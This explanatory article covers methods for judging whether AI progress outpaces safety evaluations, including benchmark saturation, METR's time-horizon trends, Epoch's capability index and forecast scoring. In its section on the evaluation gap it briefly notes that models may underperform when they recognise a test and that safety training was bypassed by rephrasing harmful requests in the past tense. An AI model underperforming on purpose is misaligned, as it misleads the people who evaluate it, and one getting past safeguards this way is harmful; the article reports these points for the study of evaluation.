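# How forecasters judge whether AI progress is outrunning safety evaluations

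## What is being judged, and how a judgement can be scored

Developers, governments and outside researchers use safety evaluations to assess whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, such as the ability to break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Many evaluations take place before a developer releases a model, and the release decision depends partly on the results. Evaluations take time to design, run and check, and models improve in the meantime. Forecasters, evaluators and developers therefore try to compare how fast capabilities grow with how fast people can build tests they have reason to trust.

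Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct", and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Governments initiated the report, a survey of the evidence, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

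It is tempting to compress this into the phrase that progress is outrunning evaluations. The trouble is that the two rates have no common unit, and people use the phrase for at least four different claims:

- Capability growth has sped up.
- Tests saturate sooner than anyone can build replacements.
- Test results no longer show what a model can do.
- People take decisions before the evidence is in.

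Any of these can be true while the other three are false. Seeing why takes a little vocabulary.

### Reading the measurements

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Because the set is finite, every score depends partly on luck. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval (a range built by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100) runs from roughly 84% to 96%, so another model that scores 93% is not necessarily better.

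Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100. In the talk *AI in 2025*, Gleave (2025), the head of the research organisation FAR.AI, follows scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from barely above random guessing in 2023 to 90% and more in late 2025. At that level the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models all score so well that it no longer separates them. The curve also flattens, which a careless reader may mistake for a slowdown in AI.

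People who study trends therefore prefer scales with no upper limit. One is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For the best systems of late 2025, Bengio and colleagues give just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones saturate, so the scale can extend beyond the range of any single test.

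Time horizons grow by multiplication, so analysts usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. On this scale, growth with a constant doubling time is a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same growth curves upward more and more steeply, which looks like acceleration even though the doubling time is constant. A trend line is the line that best fits the points. To judge whether growth has sped up, analysts check whether one straight line fits all the points or the slope changes somewhere.

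Extrapolating means extending a trend past the last data point. Bengio and colleagues do this with a study in which AI systems completed 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, and the length of tasks they could complete doubled every seven months. If that continued, they write, systems could complete tasks of several days by 2030. Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. Over four years, 30 minutes grows to about 58 hours, or roughly a week and a half of full-time work, if the length doubles every seven months, and to some 2,000 hours, or a working year, if it doubles every four.

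### How the four claims come apart

Models can outgrow a test even if their progress doesn't speed up. Suppose the longest task in a test takes a skilled person 12 hours, the best model has a time horizon of one hour, and horizons double every six months. Models will pass the top of the test in less than two years. If the test's makers add tasks twice as long, they delay this by six months. If those tasks take a year to build, the makers fall further behind with every round.

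Progress can also speed up without saturation. If the best model can manage only five-minute tasks and the doubling time falls from six months to three, progress becomes twice as fast, but the 12-hour tasks are still nearly two years away.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced both questions at once in May 2026. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its suites of hacking tests, Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The longest task was 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so AISI could not tell from this suite how long a task would have to be before the models began to fail. Both models also beat AISI's earlier trend, but the institute said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break from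 that trend or part of a new, faster one.

How common is saturation? Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. For each they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between the best (s₁) and the fifth (s₅) with the noise to be expected from a finite test:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to SE and near 0 when the gap is much larger than SE. It was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

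The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it sounds because it depends on how the index counts questions. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions grows, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number in the formula instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the comparison. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, their method treats the test as having 20 questions and gives an index of 0.84, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.03. When they compared the two methods, the benchmarks ranked very similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore a good guide to how benchmarks rank by saturation, but a poor guide to how many are saturated.

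The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore stop distinguishing between the leading models within two years. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a general rule.

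The index detects when the leading models' scores are close together, which can also happen at a low score if all the models are stuck. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that in practice it is hard to tell from saturation. They also did not measure how long a replacement takes to build, which is the other half of the claim about replacements. They point out that saturation can be good news, because models that top out on a valid test of a well-defined skill may have mastered that skill.

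A saturated test still shows the minimum a model can do. The claim that results no longer show what a model can do is more damaging, because it would mean the score itself is misleading. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs on tests and how it performs in the world, and they attribute it to three limits of testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the abilities they are named for. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut, and it may have seen the same questions in its training data. Good scores also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice,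 but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every way in which a system will fail. Other researchers got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Tests can overstate or understate what AI can do. They tend to overstate how useful it is. For example, an agent's code may pass the automatic checks and still need hours of human repair. When tests are used to judge danger, the greater worry is that they understate the model's abilities, either because the testers did not draw them out fully or because the model underperformed, which can happen when it recognises a test. A safety evaluation often has to show that a model cannot do some particular thing, which Bengio and colleagues hold is difficult to prove with high confidence. Similarly, they say that finding no risk through red-teaming, in which people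 play the attacker and search for weaknesses, does not mean that the risk is low. These problems, along with the shortcuts and leaked questions, would remain even if AI progress stopped.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues develop the claim about decisions more fully than the others, under the name "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They write that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws take years.

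One of their examples is the rule that ties a developer's duties to the computing power used to train a model. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by using more computing power while it answers, and a threshold based on training does not cover that use.

Companies face the dilemma too. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for an interim update of October 2025, that the companies could neither prove nor exclude this risk. The companies still had to decide whether to release the models, since holding a model back is also a decision.

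Evidence can be missing because evaluators cannot run a model, regardless of how good their tests are or how fast AI is progressing. AISI examines models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reported that, according to a letter AISI published in September 2026, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1.

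The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, but its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, goes further when speaking for himself. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the report's launch in February 2026, he said that AI advances much faster than the means of managing its risks. He was comparing AI progress with safeguards, and a field could have excellent tests but no defence against the risks they reveal, so his remark does not directly support any of the four claims about evaluations.

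### What a piece of evidence can change

Gleave observed that people draw opposite conclusions from the same rising benchmark curves. Some infer that AI will soon do the cognitive work of remote employees. Others reply that science does not consist of multiple-choice questions, and that software engineers do much more than solve well-specified problems. He found both views plausible, and thought the uncertainty would last until people had benchmarks good enough to tell which was right.

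The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same data if the other is true. Your odds on the hypotheses after seeing the data should equal your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose someone thinks steady growth is three times as likely as a recent speed-up. A new model then scores 99% on an easy test, a result that had a 95% probability under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the high score leaves the odds at three to one. If the model then completes a task that had a 60% probability under the speed-up and 20% under steady growth, the ratio is 3 in favour of the speed-up, and the odds become even.

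Once a test is saturated, every serious hypothesis predicts a near-perfect score, so the score is not evidence for one over another. The date of saturation may still be informative, for instance if it came a year earlier than steady growth implied, but only to someone who worked out the expected date in advance, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that one's favourite hypothesis predicted the result all along.

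### Scoring the forecaster

Forecasters guard against this by writing down probabilities and letting others score them. The standard tool is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance that a model will pass a certain hacking test by December, and another gives 30%. If the model passes, the first scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.0025 and 0.09, and their order is reversed.

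So the forecaster who said 30% did better on this question, but a single outcome can't show which of the two is better calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so judging it takes a long record of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the events they give 5% should happen, and this event may be one of those.

The ranking of the two forecasters can change over many questions. Suppose they give the same probabilities, 5% and 30%, on 100 similar questions. If five of the events happen, the forecaster at 5% does much worse on those five but still has the better average, 0.0475 against 0.11. If 30 happen, the average is 0.2725 for the forecaster at 5% and 0.21 for the one at 30%. They tie if the events happen 17.5% of the time. The error is squared because this rewards people, in the long run, for stating what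 they really believe.

A single event still gives some evidence about which forecast was better. If the two forecasts are rival hypotheses about the chance of the event, its occurrence favours the higher number by a likelihood ratio of 0.30 to 0.05, or six to one. An observer who had trusted the lower number ten times as much as the higher one should still trust it more, but by a factor of less than two.

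AI forecasts are also harder to score because the questions are rarely independent. Ten questions about what models will be able to do by the end of a year may all depend on one unexpectedly strong release. A forecaster who predicted rapid progress that year would then be right on all ten, but the record would contain hardly more information about their calibration than a single event would have given.

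## METR's time-horizon series: one data set, several doubling times

Much of the argument about whether AI progress has sped up depends on one series of measurements. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has estimated time horizons for leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 onwards. By fitting a line through all of them, METR finds that the horizon doubles every six and a half months, but the doubling time falls to three months when it leaves out models from before 2024. Both figures come from the same table.

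### From human working time to a horizon

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours.

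METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For the 21 tasks without human times, it used researchers' estimates. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Models fail more often on longer tasks. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones:

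P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are estimated by the fit. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), a point on the same curve, so METR doesn't need a separate experiment to find it. Finally, METR fits a trend line to the leading models' horizons by release date, on a logarithmic scale, and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

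METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% success rate is 0 logits and an 80% rate, or odds of four to one, is ln 4 = 1.39 logits. The success rate therefore falls by 1.39 / 3.42 = 0.41 logits each time the task length doubles, which cuts the odds of success by a third.

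### What the slope means for someone who needs reliability

The chance of success changes slowly with task length, rising only from 50% to 60% when a 289-minute task is halved. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an agent with the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work. Its 50% horizon would be its half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third as long, or 93 minutes instead of 27.

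Extending the same curve gives horizons of about seven minutes at 90% success, two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too unreliable to take literally. METR explains on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

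The slope of the logistic curve is also doubtful. The curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them, and the fit can only accommodate those failures by flattening the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested the effect by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

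In the 2025 study, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The tenfold gap for Opus 4.5 therefore seems to show that newer models can do longer tasks without becoming correspondingly reliable, but it may just be noise in β, the fitted slope. When METR made all the models share one slope, the fit predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve it tried. METR's published adjustments imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 horizons of roughly eight hours at 50% and 95 minutes at 80%, a fivefold gap, compared with 12 hours and 70 minutes under the standard fit.

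A 50% horizon describes a model's success rate across tasks of a given length, not its chance of success on each task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, found the same pattern across the data. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running the agent again will therefore often not help. Users need to know beforehand which tasks it can do, and they can't learn that from the horizon.

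People worried about misuse may find an 80% success rate too strict a standard, because an attacker can often tolerate failures. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system that completed month-long tasks only half the time.

The choice of success rate has made much less difference to the estimated doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 289 minutes, 3.42 doublings above its 80% horizon. If that gap stays constant, later models will reach 289 minutes at 80% success in 22 months at METR's slowest recent rate and in ten months at its fastest.

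### Three start dates

The 207-day doubling time had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days and covered models from 2019 to early 2025. The estimate depended on the start date. With only models from 2024, the doubling time on the same tasks was 143 days. An earlier exploratory analysis that left out the shortest tasks found a doubling time of about three months for 2024, but Kwa and colleagues thought this result was too fragile to extrapolate.

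In January 2026 METR published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, which increased the number of tasks at least eight hours long from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The last column of the table shows the projected horizon one year later, starting from 320 minutes, at each of the new doubling times.

| Window starts | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | 320 minutes becomes, after a year |
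|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The lowest projection is about half a working week, and the highest is more than two working weeks. The difference comes only from the choice of which older models to leave out.

METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the first row combines their old estimates with the new ones for other models. This is partly why the long-run figure hardly moved while the other two fell.

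The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because the new tasks lowered the time horizons of early models and raised those of later ones. The March 2023 GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and the November version from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. Opus 4.5 had 54 times the horizon of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. Its interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which overlaps the old suite's 129 to 211. METR gives no interval for the window starting in 2024.

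Nguyen and Fithian found a reason to be especially careful with the early models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, whereas METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The GPT-4 models at the start of the 2023 window are in this flat range, and some of the revised horizons for models in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

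However, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be an exact match). METR's line therefore tracks something real about the models, even where "minutes" is a poor name for the unit.

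### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made all the curves a little too flat. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

METR's note on the change gave no revised doubling times, but lowering the late points makes the line less steep and so lengthens the doubling time. The effect is modest. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays any given horizon by four weeks at the fastest January rate and nine weeks at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues had used OpenAI's o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes, to make the general point that a forecast depends less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. With a doubling time of 218 days,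 a horizon of one working month was 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8.

The same note lists larger uncertainties than the one METR corrected. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important, and thinks it often shifts estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6 scored 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, mainly because it did very well on five public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

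Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. At the January rates, the best model's time horizon would have grown from 320 minutes to 6.9, 7.9 or 9.4 hours by then. The full-suite result for Opus 4.6 is above all three, and the private-only result is between the lower two. One model's result isn't enough to show which rate is right when leaving out a few dozen tasks changes it this much.

Errors in the human times can distort the trend in horizons as well as their level. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest are likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. METR's simulations suggest that this noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but that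 removing it may lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. Because the noise inflates mainly the newest models' horizons, it can make a steady trend appear to accelerate.

### Bends, curves and a predicted plateau

Independent analysts have refitted METR's public data with a line that may bend once, and found a bend in March or April 2024, with faster growth after it. The bent line scored better than both a straight line and a quadratic curve on criteria that penalise extra parameters. When one analyst repeatedly refitted the line with a random fifth of the models removed, half of the bends fell between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. The penalties are also somewhat too small for the bent line, because the analyst can try every possible date for the bend.

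A smooth curve can fit the data as well as a trend with a bend if the older models are left out. Another reanalysis used the new task suite and models up to December 2025. A constant doubling time, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well, but they implied very different time horizons for the following years.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI progress is levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. The fit placed the inflection point on 6 June 2025, before the paper was published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

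The comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they measured error in minutes and chose their curve to minimise that error, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. An error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A curve could put GPT-2's two-second horizon at a thousandth of a second with almost no effect on its total error. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the same data they used to fit them.

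Their theory of why growth looked exponential is a better argument. In it, capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid. As one levels off, the next takes over, so total capability keeps growing until the last one levels off. They fitted a version with two technologies, the base model and its training to reason step by step, and estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In their view, continued exponential growth then depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and a curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether one is coming.

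METR replies to logistic fits in general that it has seen no slowdown, and that the left half of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but a ceiling could still exist.

The simple sigmoid has since failed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one placed around June 2025. The best models then had horizons of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling must be near 200. Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the data, scored 289 minutes on the same suite. That alone proved little, because its confidence interval began at 110 minutes, well below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours on the new suite. With METR's corrections for private tasks and noisy human times both applied, its lowest estimate is still 5 hours 9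 minutes. The new suite gives some models longer horizons than the old one, by 55% for GPT-5, but this would account for only a small part of the gap between 200 minutes and 12 hours.

The two-technology version is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that. METR's chart, as Nguyen and Fithian found it in October, ends with Claude Mythos Preview in May, so it has no points from the period of the projected plateau. Both the projection and the exponential were too low in early 2026. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives less than four hours by the time of Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, although the exponential forecasts turned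 out too low in early 2026 rather than too high.

### Choosing the window after seeing the data

It is easy to find a period of fast growth if one can choose the start date. On the new suite, the best horizon hardly moved during 2023, from 3.5 minutes in March to 3.6 in November, and GPT-4o reached only about five minutes in May 2024. A trend line that starts in 2024 starts at the end of this flat period, so some of its steepness may be catching up. It also rests on few models, so the most recent and least certain horizons influence it heavily. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in that shorter trend for this reason. They also noted that the speed-up might be temporary, if developers had made the easy gains from training models to act as agents and would soon run out of them.

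Including every model since 2019 is also a choice. If developers changed how they train models in 2024, the GPT-2 era may be a poor guide to the present, and an average over both periods would describe neither. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that growth since 2024 looked faster, that o3 was above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and that future work should test for a change of slope. Most of the evidence for a change comes from later models, so it can be used to test a hypothesis that was already written down.

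In a METR note (2026), one of the study's main authors estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. A doubling time of 207 days would give a factor of 2.5 over that period, and the 143-day estimate from the 2024 models would give 3.8. The three-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues thought too fragile implies a factor of about eight. The estimates from shorter windows were therefore closer to the later growth, but the margin of error is wide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the start of the period, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about three to twelve times as long. The same author warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

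It helps to fix the rules in advance and to publish trends for more than one time window. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits one line starting in 2019 and another starting in 2023. It also fits a line to an earlier period alone and compares the result with later models. But it leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because METR considers such values unreliable. This rule is reasonable for any single measurement, but it biases the trend because it removes only high values, and a fast trend produces more of them.

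The 16-hour limit provides another check on the windows. It is three times Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 1.6 doublings. Counting from that model's release in late November 2025, the best model would reach 16 hours in mid-April 2026 at the 2024 window's doubling time, in June at the 2023 window's and at the start of October at the 2019 window's. METR added Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about 16 hours on 8 May. Anyone who started building longer tasks when Opus 4.5 came out and planned by the seven-month trend would have expected to have ten months to finish them, but would have had only about five.

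## Epoch AI's tests for a change of speed in its capability index

METR's doubling time depends heavily on the year in which the trend line starts. Epoch AI ran a test on its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the date of the change in trend was estimated from the data. The estimated date was April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and by about 15 a year afterwards. The index draws on dozens of benchmarks, so it might serve as a separate check on METR's series, though critics doubt that it is separate and some doubt that it can measure speed at all.

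### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark on which every model scores near zero separates them no better than a saturated one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks so that each covers the range in which it still separates models. Three of the five authors work at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

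score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of ability.

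This formula can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 88%. On a harder benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Y is two units above X and Z is two units above Y, so Z is four units above X. Z would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which would hardly distinguish it from a better model.

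The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different exams. An item in that theory is a single question, but Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one item because only average scores are available for many benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores.

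The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the zero and the size of a point. If Epoch had put GPT-5 at 170, the trend would go from 16 points a year to 30, but the ratio between the two rates would be the same. Epoch AI notes in its methodology that the two reference models have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

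Giving each model a single ability score hides some differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

### How soon would a doubling show?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In their main example, model ability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. A typical run had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They gave each model a random quarter of the benchmarks, added noise to the scores, and threw out those near 0% or 100%. They then estimated the models' abilities from the remaining scores.

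Epoch AI then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, again letting the fit determine the date of the bend, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. They counted an acceleration if this slope ratio passed a threshold. They could detect the doubling in the speed of progress about three months after it began. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long, while speeding up progress by a factor of two, four or eight made little difference.

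The method also raises false alarms. On simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm multiplies the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a prior estimate of 10% to about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to prompt further investigation. In a summary for general readers, Epoch AI wrote that the method could reliably detect a doubling within two to three months, but did not mention the false alarms. The detection time means little without the false alarm rate, because a method that always raised an alarm would detect every doubling immediately.

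Real data are also sparse. Epoch counts 17 record-setting models between December 2021 and December 2025, about one every three months, so anyone who tried to identify a new speed-up after three months would be relying on one or two models.

### The bend of April 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a change in slope in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, a reported ratio of 1.95. This was below their detection threshold of 2, though there were too few models to distinguish 1.95 from 2. The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equal 20 points on the public index, so the two slopes are about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year.

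Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the index, with 149 models released up to December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a record, tried 5,000 dates for the bend in the trend, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. Epoch estimates that the index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

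Epoch's tests are fair evidence that its capability index began rising faster, but poor evidence of how much faster. A line with a bend fit the data better than a straight line on AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The odds in favour of the bent line were 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. When Epoch resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line fit better in about 90% of the samples on AIC and 80% on BIC. The real support is somewhat weaker than these figures imply because, as with METR's data, the date of the bend was chosen to fit the data.

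Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the interval for the date of the change had ended.

The fitted line bends before September 2024 partly because Epoch requires its two segments to meet. If scores jumped that month and then rose faster, the line has to bend earlier to reach the new level. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, o1-mini scores 136.6 and the best model without reasoning released in September 2024 scores 132.7, a gap of about 4 points. With slopes that differ by about 7 points a year, a jump of that size moves the meeting point back by almost seven months, to February 2024.

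The acceleration may also be partly the end of a pause after GPT-4. In the same table, the best score among models without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. These models therefore sped up as well, at about the time of the bend. METR's horizons had also been nearly flat during 2023. This reading is tentative because the older scores are uncertain by several points and these dates, too, were picked after seeing the data.

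### Eight curves and four measures

The test of April 2024 compared a bent line only with a straight one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) extends the comparison to eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

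| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Line with at most one bend | One straight line, or two that meet | Constant after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
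| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

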